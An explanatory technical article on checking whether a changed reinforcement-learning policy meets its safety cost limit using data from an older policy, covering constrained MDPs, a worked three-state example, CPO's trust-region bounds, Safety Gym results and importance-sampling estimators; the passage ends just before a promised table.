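# Estimating whether a changed policy meets its safety constraints from data collected under another policy

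## What has to be estimated, and where the errors come from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the temperatures in a data centre), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory. Training changes the policy so that its trajectories earn more reward.

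People often care about more than reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself, wreck the plant around it or injure someone working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which the designer assigns to unsafe states or actions, and limits how much cost a policy may accumulate on average.

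The data available for checking whether a new policy stays within the safety limit usually come from an older policy, which spent its time in different states. Running the new policy would answer the question directly, but if the policy is unsafe, doing so would cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A plain Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state and action affects that chance. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost C and a limit κ, the problem is to choose the policy π that maximises

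J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ κ.

Both sums run over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, ... of a trajectory, and E is the average over the trajectories π might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. At γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps from now counts about a third as much as the same cost now.

The formulation is older than deep learning. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while increasing throughput. Researchers still use the formulation almost unchanged. For example, *SGPC* (2026), a safe-learning method, starts from the same constrained problem.

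*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a CMDP limits the expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that every trajectory stays under the limit. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint even if it incurs a very high cost in one run out of a hundred and none in the other ninety-nine. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies seven common forms of constraint, including stricter ones such as a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions another option, conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over some worst fraction of outcomes.

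Expected cost is still one of the most popular choices. One reason, according to Wachi and colleagues, is that it has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. Any method that estimates one can therefore estimate the other. But even a perfect estimate of expected cost does not show how bad the worst trajectories are. Switching to a stricter constraint would not remove the difficulty with old data, because all of these quantities depend on which trajectories the policy produces.

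### Expected cost as an average over states

To see where that dependence sits, it helps to stop thinking about whole trajectories and ask how much time the policy spends in each state. The state-visitation distribution is

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step t. The sum adds these probabilities over all steps, discounted by γ per step. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1−γ), the factor (1−γ) makes d^π(s) sum to one over all states. Equivalently, if a run stops with probability 1−γ at every step, including the first, then d^π(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s when the run stops.

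Expected cost follows from these shares by swapping the order of two sums. The expected cost at step t is the probability of each state at that step, times the probability of each action there, times the cost of the pair:

J_C(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s P(s_t = s | π) Σ_a π(a | s) C(s, a).

The cost of a state-action pair does not depend on the step at which it happens, so one can add up over time first. What gathers in front of each state is Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π), which is d^π(s)/(1−γ). Hence

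J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) C(s, a).

Replacing C with R in this identity gives the expected reward. Achiam and colleagues start their analysis from the same identity. It is convenient to multiply both sides by (1−γ) and work with the normalised cost, which is the average cost per step when states are drawn from d^π and actions from π.

The policy appears in this formula twice, in π(a | s) and in d^π. The first is easy to compute because the new policy is a program, so anyone can give it a state and read off its action probabilities. Almost all the difficulty in the subject comes from d^π, because the visitation shares also depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown for a robot arm or a cooling system.

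### A three-state example

A toy environment illustrates this with numbers small enough to check by hand. It has three states, called normal, exposed and harmed, and the agent starts in normal. In each state it can take a bold step or a careful one. A bold step leads from normal to exposed, and from exposed to harmed. A careful step leads to normal from either of those two states. The agent can never leave harmed. Each step in harmed has a safety cost of 1, and steps in the other two states have a cost of 0. Bold steps presumably earn more reward, which is the reason to take them, but the cost does not depend on how much more. The safety constraint limits the discounted time the agent spends in unsafe states, which is one of the seven forms in Wachi and colleagues' survey.

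Let γ = 0.9. The data policy, which produced the trajectories, takes the bold action with probability 0.1 in every state. The target policy, whose cost we want to estimate, takes it with probability 0.3.

Write b for the probability of a bold step. The agent can only get to exposed by a bold step from normal, and it arrives one step later, which brings in one extra factor of γ:

d(exposed) = γ b × d(normal).

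It gets to harmed by a bold step from exposed, or by having been there already:

d(harmed) = γ b × d(exposed) + γ × d(harmed), so d(harmed) = γ b × d(exposed)/(1−γ).

For the data policy, γb is 0.09 and the three shares are in the proportion 1 : 0.09 : 0.081. Dividing each term by the total, 1.171, gives shares of 0.854, 0.077 and 0.069. For the target policy, γb is 0.27, the proportion is 1 : 0.27 : 0.729, and the total is 1.999.

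| State | Share under the data policy | Share under the target policy | Target ÷ data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.59 |
| Exposed | 0.077 | 0.135 | 1.76 |
| Harmed | 0.069 | 0.365 | 5.27 |

Only the harmed state has a cost, which is 1, so its share is also the normalised cost. This is 0.069 for the data policy and 0.365 for the target (0.69 and 3.65 as discounted sums). Tripling the boldness multiplies the cost by about 5.3. For very small b the factor would be close to nine, because harm takes two bold steps in a row. It is lower here because the target policy spends much less of its time in the normal state, so it has fewer chances to take the first of those steps.

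Both policies eventually reach the harmed state, because any policy that is sometimes bold will at some point be bold twice in a row. This takes 110 steps on average under the data policy and about 14 under the target policy. With any normalised limit between 0.07 and 0.36, the data policy would pass and the target policy would fail.

These figures are exact because the transition rules are given. In a real problem those rules are unknown, and the question is how closely we can estimate 0.365 using only trajectories from the data policy.

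### Estimating a policy's cost from its own trajectories

When the trajectories come from the very policy under test, the job is easy in principle. Run the policy n times, add up the discounted cost of each run, and take the mean:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i G_i, where G_i is the discounted cost of trajectory i.

This is on-policy estimation. Sutton and Barto explain why it works in the *Monte Carlo Methods* chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. Each trajectory gives an independent estimate with the right expected value, so the average over n trajectories has no systematic error. The standard deviation of the average's error, called the standard error, falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories.

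In the three-state example the standard error has an exact value. If a trajectory first enters harmed at step T, its normalised cost works out to γ^T: 0.81 for a run that goes straight there in two steps, almost nothing for one that stays out for fifty. Under the data policy these costs average 0.069, with a standard deviation of 0.162. A hundred trajectories therefore give a standard error of 0.016, nearly a quarter of the quantity itself, and ten thousand bring it down to 0.0016. (Real trajectories have to end somewhere, but cutting them off after a hundred steps changes the cost by less than 0.0001.)

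Some researchers check safety constraints by running the policy itself. Vignola and colleagues note that computing the expected cost exactly would need infinitely many trajectories, and in their experiments they average the costs of a finite batch of separate evaluation runs at each training episode. The time needed grows quickly when runs are slow. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, cite the cooling system of Google's data centres, where one step of interaction takes five minutes. A million such steps would take more than nine years, and each would run the policy whose safety is still in doubt.

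### What a changed policy does to the estimate

So there is a strong reason to reuse old trajectories, and sometimes they are the only data available. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the offline version of the problem, in which the algorithm has to find a policy within its cost limit using only a fixed dataset from another policy. The same need arises during ordinary training. Before each update, it would help to know the cost of the proposed policy, but the fresh trajectories come from the current one. Achiam and colleagues point out that this calls for off-policy evaluation, the estimation of one policy from another's data, and that off-policy evaluation is hard.

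Estimation is hard even when the environment does not change. In the toy example, the rules for moving between states and the cost of harm are the same for both policies, and only the probability of a bold step differs. But each action affects the next state, and the policy then acts from that state, so a modest change in behaviour compounds into a large change in where the agent spends its time. By the third step of a run, the data policy has reached the harmed state with probability 0.019, and the target policy with probability 0.153. The recorded trajectories are samples from the data policy's distribution, but the estimate concerns the target policy's.

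The term "distributional shift" can mislead here, because much of the literature on it is about environments that change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a change in the transition dynamics as a shift in a component of the system, but not an update to the policy. Off-policy evaluation, by contrast, assumes that the dynamics stay fixed and the policy changes. Careful design cannot avoid the resulting mismatch between the data and the new policy. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, a policy learned from old data is supposed to differ from the one that collected them and perform better, so it will also visit different states.

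### Two kinds of error

Suppose someone ignores all this, averages the cost over the data policy's trajectories, and reports the result as the target policy's cost. The error splits neatly in two:

estimate − J_C(target) = [estimate − J_C(data)] + [J_C(data) − J_C(target)].

The first bracket is sampling error. It comes from having finitely many trajectories, is roughly as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, and shrinks as data accumulate. The second bracket is shift error. It comes from using states visited by the data policy to evaluate a policy that visits different ones, and it does not depend on the number of trajectories, n. In the example, it is 0.069 − 0.365 = −0.296 in normalised terms.

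More data can make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. With a hundred trajectories, the naive estimate is about 18 standard errors below the true value of 0.365. With ten thousand, it is more than 180 below, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.066 to 0.072. Chen and colleagues describe the bias that such mismatches cause in offline learning as uncontrolled and difficult to eliminate, and give this as a reason why practitioners still rely so heavily on running the policy itself.

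Shift error can be corrected, at least in part, but the correction usually increases the sampling error. For example, runs that go straight to harm in two bold steps make up 1 per cent of the data policy's trajectories and 9 per cent of the target's, so each such run in the data has to count nine times when estimating the target policy's results. A batch of a hundred trajectories contains one of these runs on average, but more than a third of such batches contain none, and others contain two or three. Counting each run nine times also multiplies this variation between batches by nine.

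The pattern holds beyond toy problems. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), a survey from a field that routinely evaluates new policies on logged data, warns that the reweighted estimate has high variance when the two policies are far apart. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several families of estimator and found that those that learn a model or a value function instead of using weights also did worse as the mismatch between policies grew.

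A reweighted estimate can have lower variance than one obtained by running the target policy itself if the data policy is designed for the evaluation. Chen and colleagues design such a policy and prove that it reduces variance in this way while keeping the expected cost of collecting the data within a set bound. Their method requires control over how the data are collected, so it doesn't help with existing trajectories.

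For those, the literature offers four main approaches:

- Keep the new policy so close to the old one that the old states remain nearly right, and use a surrogate, an estimate that takes its states from the data policy and its actions from the target policy.
- Reweight each recorded trajectory by an importance weight, its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the data policy.
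- Work out how often the target policy would visit each state, as *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does step by step from logged transitions, and correct the data by the visitation ratio, the target policy's share of a state divided by that state's frequency in the data.
- Train a cost critic, a function that predicts future cost from a state and an action, and average its predictions over the starting states and the target policy's actions there.

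## Staying close to the policy that produced the data

Someone training a policy, unlike an outside evaluator, can choose which policy to evaluate next. Achiam and colleagues used this in their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO). It improves a policy in small steps and checks the safety limit at each one.

Their argument starts with the ideal update, which would choose the highest-reward policy among those that are within some distance of the current one and have an expected cost under the limit. This search would depend on accurate off-policy evaluation of every candidate.

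CPO therefore considers only candidates very close to the current policy. After each step, it runs the new policy to collect fresh trajectories for the next, so it never has to estimate the effect of a large change in behaviour from old data. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a paper on the same family of methods, explains why this can work. Action values estimated from one policy's data are a good guide to another policy's performance if the two policies visit similar states, and similar policies do. How similar they have to be can be derived mathematically.

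### An exact formula for the difference between two policies

Achiam and colleagues start from an identity in Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The identity is usually written for reward but also holds for cost.

Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under the data policy π. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on:

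A(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

With costs, a positive advantage is bad news: the action leads to more harm than π's usual behaviour would.

Now run the target policy π′ instead, and add up these advantages along its trajectory, discounting as usual. The C terms add up to the discounted cost of the trajectory. The V terms cancel in pairs, because step 0 contributes +γV(s₁) and step 1 contributes −γV(s₁), and so on down the line. Only −V(s₀) survives, and its average over starting states is −J_C(π). The expected sum of advantages is therefore exactly J_C(π′) − J_C(π). Grouping the sum by state, as in the previous section, gives

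J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a).

In the three-state example, the data policy's expected future cost is 0.69 from normal, 1.46 from exposed and 10 from harmed. A bold step has an advantage of 0.9 × 1.46 − 0.69 = 0.62 from normal and 0.9 × 10 − 1.46 = 7.54 from exposed. A careful step has an advantage of −0.07 from normal and −0.84 from exposed. The target policy is bold with probability 0.3, so its average advantage is 0.138 in normal and 1.675 in exposed. It is zero in harmed, where the agent's actions make no difference. Weighting the averages for normal and exposed by the target policy's shares of time in those states, 0.500 and 0.135, gives 0.296. Adding the data policy's normalised cost of 0.069 gives 0.365, which is the target policy's true normalised cost.

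### The surrogate

The identity still contains the target policy's unknown visitation, d^π′. The surrogate is what remains after putting the data policy's visitation in its place:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a).

The data policy's trajectories are enough to estimate this. They supply the states, and weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s) corrects for the changed action probabilities. In the example, the weight is 3 for a bold step and 0.78 for a careful one. Each weight applies to a single action, so the weights are not multiplied together over a long trajectory. The advantages also need to be estimated, usually with a learned value function.

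How wrong is the surrogate? Subtracting it from the identity leaves

J_C(π′) − L_C(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s [d^π′(s) − d^π(s)] × Ā(s),

where Ā(s) is the target policy's average advantage in state s. If the two policies are the same, both factors are zero: the visitation has not changed, and a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero by definition. For a small change, each factor grows roughly in proportion to the change, so their product grows with its square. The surrogate therefore has the right value and the right slope at the data policy, which is what "correct to first order" means.

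| Probability of a bold step | Surrogate | True normalised cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0815 | 0.0819 | 0.0004 |
| 0.12 | 0.0939 | 0.0952 | 0.0014 |
| 0.30 | 0.316 | 0.365 | 0.049 |

Doubling the change from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly quadruples the error, but it is still tiny. At 0.3 the error is no longer tiny, because the target policy spends 13.5 per cent of its time in the exposed state, where a bold step does the damage, while the surrogate still uses the data policy's 7.7 per cent. If the limit were 0.33, the surrogate would pass a policy that breaks it.

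### Bounding the error

The error formula contains the unknown visitation d^π′, so nobody can compute the error from the data. Achiam and colleagues instead bound it by the product of 1/(1−γ), the total change in visitation, and the largest absolute average advantage in any state, ε = max_s |Ā(s)|.

For the change in visitation they prove a new result:

Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × E[D_TV(s)], with D_TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|.

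D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and the average runs over states in the data. The factor 1/(1−γ) is there because one different action can change every later state, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of later steps that count after discounting. Putting the pieces together,

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[D_TV(s)].

The last term penalizes moving away from the data policy. Apart from ε, we can calculate it without knowing which states the target policy would visit. But ε is a maximum over all states, which we can only estimate from a finite dataset.

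*Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2020) traces this kind of bound to Kakade and Langford, whose version covered only policies that mix a new policy into the old one. Later work extended it to arbitrary policies, and Achiam and colleagues tightened it by using the average distance between the policies instead of their distance in the worst state.

Even so, the bound is too loose to be useful here. For the target policy with boldness 0.3, D_TV is 0.2 in every state and ε is 1.675, so the penalty on the normalised cost is about 6.0, although that cost cannot exceed 1. The penalty is still 5.6 if one leaves out the harmed state, where the choice of action has no effect.

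Some of the slack comes from the visitation result, which allows a total change of 3.6. Two distributions can't differ by more than 2 on this measure, and these differ by 0.71. The rest comes from ε. The bound applies the exposed state's average advantage, 1.675, to all of the change in visitation, but most of that change is in the normal and harmed states, where the average advantage is 0.138 and zero, respectively.

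The penalty shrinks quickly as the policy change gets smaller. At a boldness of 0.11 it is 0.015, which is about 40 times the surrogate's actual error but still small enough to be useful. At 0.175 the bound is about 1. With a limit of 0.33, the bound would allow policies only up to a boldness of 0.138, where the true cost is 0.12. The true cost stays under the limit up to a boldness of 0.275.

### From a penalty to a trust region

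Trust-region algorithms usually measure the distance between policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, D_TV is at most √(KL/2), so one can replace E[D_TV] in the bound with √(½ E[KL]).

An algorithm could maximise the matching lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost under the limit. Achiam and colleagues show that this would never lower the reward or break the limit if the quantities were exact. If the starting policy was safe, the algorithm would also always have an allowed policy to choose, because the penalty is zero when the policy does not change. But the penalty is so large for discount factors near 1 that the steps might be very small.

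CPO drops the penalty. It requires the surrogate cost to be under the limit κ and caps the average KL divergence from the current policy at a chosen number δ. The policies within the cap form the trust region. The price is that the new policy may exceed the limit, but by no more than the penalty could be at the edge of the region:

J_C(π′) ≤ κ + √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)².

In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. With those settings, the overshoot could be about 5,600 times ε, while the cost limits were between 0.1 and 10. The formula is useful for showing how the risk grows with the step size and the horizon, but not as a safety margin.

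In practice, the small steps produce much less error than the formula allows. With δ = 0.01, one update can raise the example policy's boldness from 0.1 to about 0.145. The worst-case formula allows an overshoot of 0.48 for this update, but the surrogate's actual error is 0.006.

Repeated small steps also help in the example. Suppose the limit is 0.33, boldness earns reward, and every estimate is exact. Without a trust region, the algorithm would raise the boldness to 0.311, where the surrogate reaches the limit but the true cost is 0.380. With the trust region, it raises the boldness to 0.145, then to 0.197, 0.255 and 0.275, collecting new trajectories after each step. At 0.275 the surrogate reaches the limit, and the true cost is just under 0.33. This is the best argument for the approach, but it depends on running every policy along the way. Someone who has only the original trajectories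 can take only the first step.

### One update of CPO

The policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, written θ. One update changes them by x and goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories. The 2017 experiments used 50,000 or 100,000 steps per batch.
2. Estimate four things from the batch: the slope g of the surrogate reward as the parameters change, the slope b of the surrogate cost, the amount c by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit (negative if the policy is safe), and a matrix H that describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction.
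3. Find the x that maximises gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ. This treats the surrogates as straight lines and the divergence as a quadratic, which is accurate for small steps. The problem looks enormous, but it reduces to one unknown for the trust region and one for each safety constraint, and with a single constraint there is an explicit solution.
4. Check the proposed step against the surrogate cost and the KL divergence themselves, without the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and shorten it until it meets both limits. This is a backtracking line search.
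5. If no step inside the trust region can bring the cost under the limit, forget about reward for this update. The recovery step moves in the direction −H⁻¹b, which lowers the surrogate cost fastest for a given divergence, as far as the trust region allows.

The line search in step 4 uses the same batch that produced the proposal and doesn't run the new policy. It therefore catches errors from the approximations in step 3 but doesn't detect when the batch happens to contain unusually little harm.

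Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety factor by constraining a tightened cost, C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. In most of their experiments, Δ is a neural network's prediction of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 20. The agent thus incurs a cost before it does any harm. The prediction also helps the estimates by turning a rare cost into one that varies smoothly from state to state.

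### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay within a safe strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, for Circle only, a simple humanoid.

The researchers mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, raising the penalty while the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under. They gave this method the same trust-region steps as CPO. They also ran trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which has no safety constraint, to check that the tasks rewarded unsafe behaviour. TRPO broke the limits, confirming that they did.

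CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there, and for the point mass it held the cost almost exactly at the limit. The primal-dual method usually finished within the limit but did not stay there throughout training. In Ant-Circle, its cost rose sharply at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the penalty was too low for the new behaviour. Starting with a very high penalty kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward. A fixed penalty was worse. In Ant-Circle, a coefficient of 1 led to huge costs, and with a coefficient of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward.

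These curves show the tightened cost in every task but Point-Gather, where episodes were so short that the researchers used no tightening. They also compared the original cost with and without tightening. Tightening generally kept the policies closer to the true limit and made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO was close to satisfying the constraint even without it.

According to the appendix, one standard way of estimating the cost advantages greatly exaggerated the slope of the cost for the more complex robots, and CPO then took unsafe steps. The researchers fixed this by tuning a parameter of the estimator. So the trust region did not protect the policy from a bad estimate of the cost it was supposed to limit.

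### Safety Gym

Two years later, CPO did much worse on a harder test. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot memorise a safe route. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared five algorithms on the suite's 18 constrained environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

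Two of the five were Lagrangian methods, which adjust a running penalty much as the primal-dual method does. Two others, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), had no constraint. PPO, like TRPO, discourages large policy changes. The figures below are averages relative to PPO, which scores 1 on each measure. The middle column counts only cost above the limit, so a policy that meets the constraint scores zero.

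| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. The Lagrangian methods earned much less reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that doesn't. CPO's excess was about 0.36 on the two simpler robots. On Doggo, a four-legged robot, it was 1.07, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO.

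Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors, infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones, and state that the result contradicts the 2017 paper. Achiam is an author of both papers. In his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes Safety Gym as the benchmark that revealed CPO's limits and led him to work on improved Lagrangian methods.

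The comparison has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues ran CPO without the tightened cost, used three random seeds per environment, and tuned the settings by hand. Their batches were smaller than in 2017, at 30,000 steps for the simpler robots and 60,000 for Doggo. Leaving out the tightened cost probably explains part of the excess but is unlikely to explain most of it, since CPO came close to its limits without it in 2017.

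A plausible explanation for the gap is that CPO works out the trade-off between reward and cost from scratch at every update, without correcting for past errors. If the surrogate slightly underestimates the cost each time, the policy can settle above the limit. A Lagrangian method keeps increasing the penalty as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the cause. However, it responds to harm that has already happened, which is a serious drawback outside a simulator.

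### What the guarantee leaves out

All the bounds so far assume that the data policy's visitation, cost and advantages are known exactly. In practice, CPO estimates them from a batch of samples and a learned value function. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO's analysis to limits on the probability of a high cost, and they state that their bounds, like CPO's, ignore errors in estimating the advantages and expected costs.

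A larger batch reduces the error from limited data, but not the error from a value function that cannot represent the true values. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that such approximation errors can corrupt policy updates and make learning oscillate or diverge. It adds that Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration and its successor, safe policy iteration, had no version for approximate value functions that kept the guarantee of improvement at every step.

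Queeney and colleagues take on the other problem, the noise from small batches. They start from TRPO, which estimates the slope g of the reward from n samples. Around this estimate they draw an ellipsoid that contains the true slope with probability at least 1−α, the equivalent in many dimensions of a confidence interval. Its size depends on Σ, the covariance of the individual samples, and on

R² = (1/n) × (d + 2√(d log(1/α)) + 2 log(1/α)),

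where d is the number of parameters in the policy. They then assume the worst slope in the ellipsoid. This subtracts a second penalty from the predicted improvement, proportional to R√(xᵀΣx), which is large for steps in directions where the samples disagree.

To turn this into an algorithm, they change the shape of the trust region. TRPO measures a step with a matrix, F, that describes how the KL divergence grows. They replace F with F + cR²Σ, where c sets the weight given to noise. The new region is narrow in noisy directions, and it widens as n grows. Because a small batch gives no information about most directions in a space of thousands of parameters, they also restrict each step to directions in which the batch provides an estimate of the region's shape.

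In their experiments, they updated policies with about 5,000 parameters after every 1,000 steps, which can be a single trajectory. Almost 40 per cent of TRPO's proposed updates had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20 per cent had at least three times. TRPO's line search catches such steps afterwards, but a trust region estimated from so little data does not have the size that the theory assumes.

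The modified algorithm proposed steps of about the intended size. Over 50 random seeds on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, its worst runs did at least as well on average as TRPO's. Its average reward was about the same as TRPO's on three tasks and higher on the fourth. To imitate an unlucky batch, the researchers shifted every estimated slope by one standard error in the unhelpful direction. The modified algorithm's reward was then 98 per cent higher than TRPO's on one task and 66 per cent higher on another.

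The theory behind this assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a trajectory are not independent, so the stated confidence level is probably too optimistic for the smallest batches. More importantly for safety, Queeney and colleagues deal only with reward. One could draw the same ellipsoid around b, the slope of the cost, and add the resulting margin to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. But the margin depends on the spread of the samples, and harm is often rare. If the advantages came from the batch alone and the batch contained no harm, the estimated slope of the cost and its spread would both be zero, so the margin would be zero only because the batch lacked evidence about harm.

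## Reweighting whole trajectories and demanding a confidence bound

CPO measures whether a new policy meets its safety constraint by running it. A policy that sets insulin doses should be checked before it is run. In a series of papers from 2015 onwards, Philip Thomas, Emma Brunskill and their co-authors argue that a policy should not be used until existing data show, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that it meets its constraint.

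Part of their case is statistical. Estimates from another policy's data can vary so much that a good number alone proves little. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore ask for a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, add an argument about who should do the work. Normally the user of a learning algorithm has to prevent bad behaviour by adding penalties to the objective, and choosing the right penalty takes expertise or extra data analysis. They want the algorithm's designer to build in the guarantee, so that a doctor, say, only has to specify what counts as harm and how small the chance of it must be. For a CMDP the requirement is

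Pr( J_C(returned policy) ≤ κ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random data, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit. Meeting this requirement takes an estimate without shift error and a bound on its sampling error.

### Weighting a whole trajectory

The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ is a long product:

P(τ | π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

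The unknown transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy π′ by its probability under the data policy π. Only the action probabilities remain:

w(τ) = Π_t π′(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t).

This is the trajectory's importance weight. Trajectory importance sampling multiplies the discounted cost G_i of each recorded trajectory by its weight and takes the mean:

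estimate = (1/n) Σ_i w(τ_i) G_i.

The proof that this has no shift error takes one line. The average of w(τ)G(τ) over the data policy's trajectories is

Σ_τ P(τ | π) × [P(τ | π′) / P(τ | π)] × G(τ) = Σ_τ P(τ | π′) G(τ) = J_C(π′).

The division is valid only if P(τ | π) is above zero for every trajectory the target policy could produce, so the data policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take. Otherwise, the sum on the left leaves out the trajectories that contain the missing actions, and since costs are never negative, the estimate is too low on average.

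Thomas and his co-authors mostly work with rewards, where missing actions make the estimate too low, which errs on the side of caution. With costs, an estimate that is too low makes a policy look safer than it is. If the normalised cost is between 0 and 1, a simple remedy is to give each trajectory a reward of one minus its cost and find a lower bound L on the target policy's expected reward. Then 1 − L is an upper bound on its expected cost, and missing actions can only raise that bound.

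### How the variance compounds

In the three-state example, a bold step has weight 3 and a careful step has weight 0.78, so the mean weight under the data policy is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, as it must be. The mean squared weight is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.605 = 1.444, so the variance is 1.444 − 1 = 0.444.

A trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its choices. Because each policy's boldness is the same in every state, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.444 with each choice, reaching 1.444²⁰, or about 1,560, after 20 choices. Dividing the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted samples that would be about as precise. With real data, the usual estimate is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For ten thousand trajectories, the effective sample size is about 1,590 after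 five choices, 250 after ten and six after twenty.

The loss depends heavily on how far the policy has moved. If the target's boldness were 0.145, as it is after CPO's first step, 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps would still have an effective sample size of about 6,400.

At a boldness of 0.3, most recorded trajectories get little weight. A run needs at least four bold steps out of 20 for its weight to exceed 1, and 87 per cent of the data policy's runs have fewer. A few runs therefore largely determine the estimate, and the runs that matter most may be missing. About 11 per cent of the target's runs have nine or more bold steps, but 10,000 runs of the data policy contain only 0.6 such runs on average, and more than half of datasets that size contain none. The estimate is usually somewhat too low, and is right on average only because it is occasionally much too high. In a safety check, an estimate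 that is too low can make an unsafe policy look safe.

### Per-decision and self-normalised weights

Much of this variance is unnecessary. An action at step 15 cannot affect the cost at step 3, but the whole-trajectory method multiplies the earlier cost by the later action's weight anyway. Per-decision importance sampling weights each cost only by the choices made up to that step:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t × w₀w₁…w_t × C(s_t, a_t),

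where w_t is the weight of the action at step t in trajectory i. It is still unbiased. Whatever has happened up to step t, the later weights average 1, so leaving them out doesn't change the expected value.

The gain in the example is large. The target policy's normalised cost is 0.260, lower than the earlier 0.365 because the runs now stop after 20 steps. The table shows how precisely each method estimates this cost.

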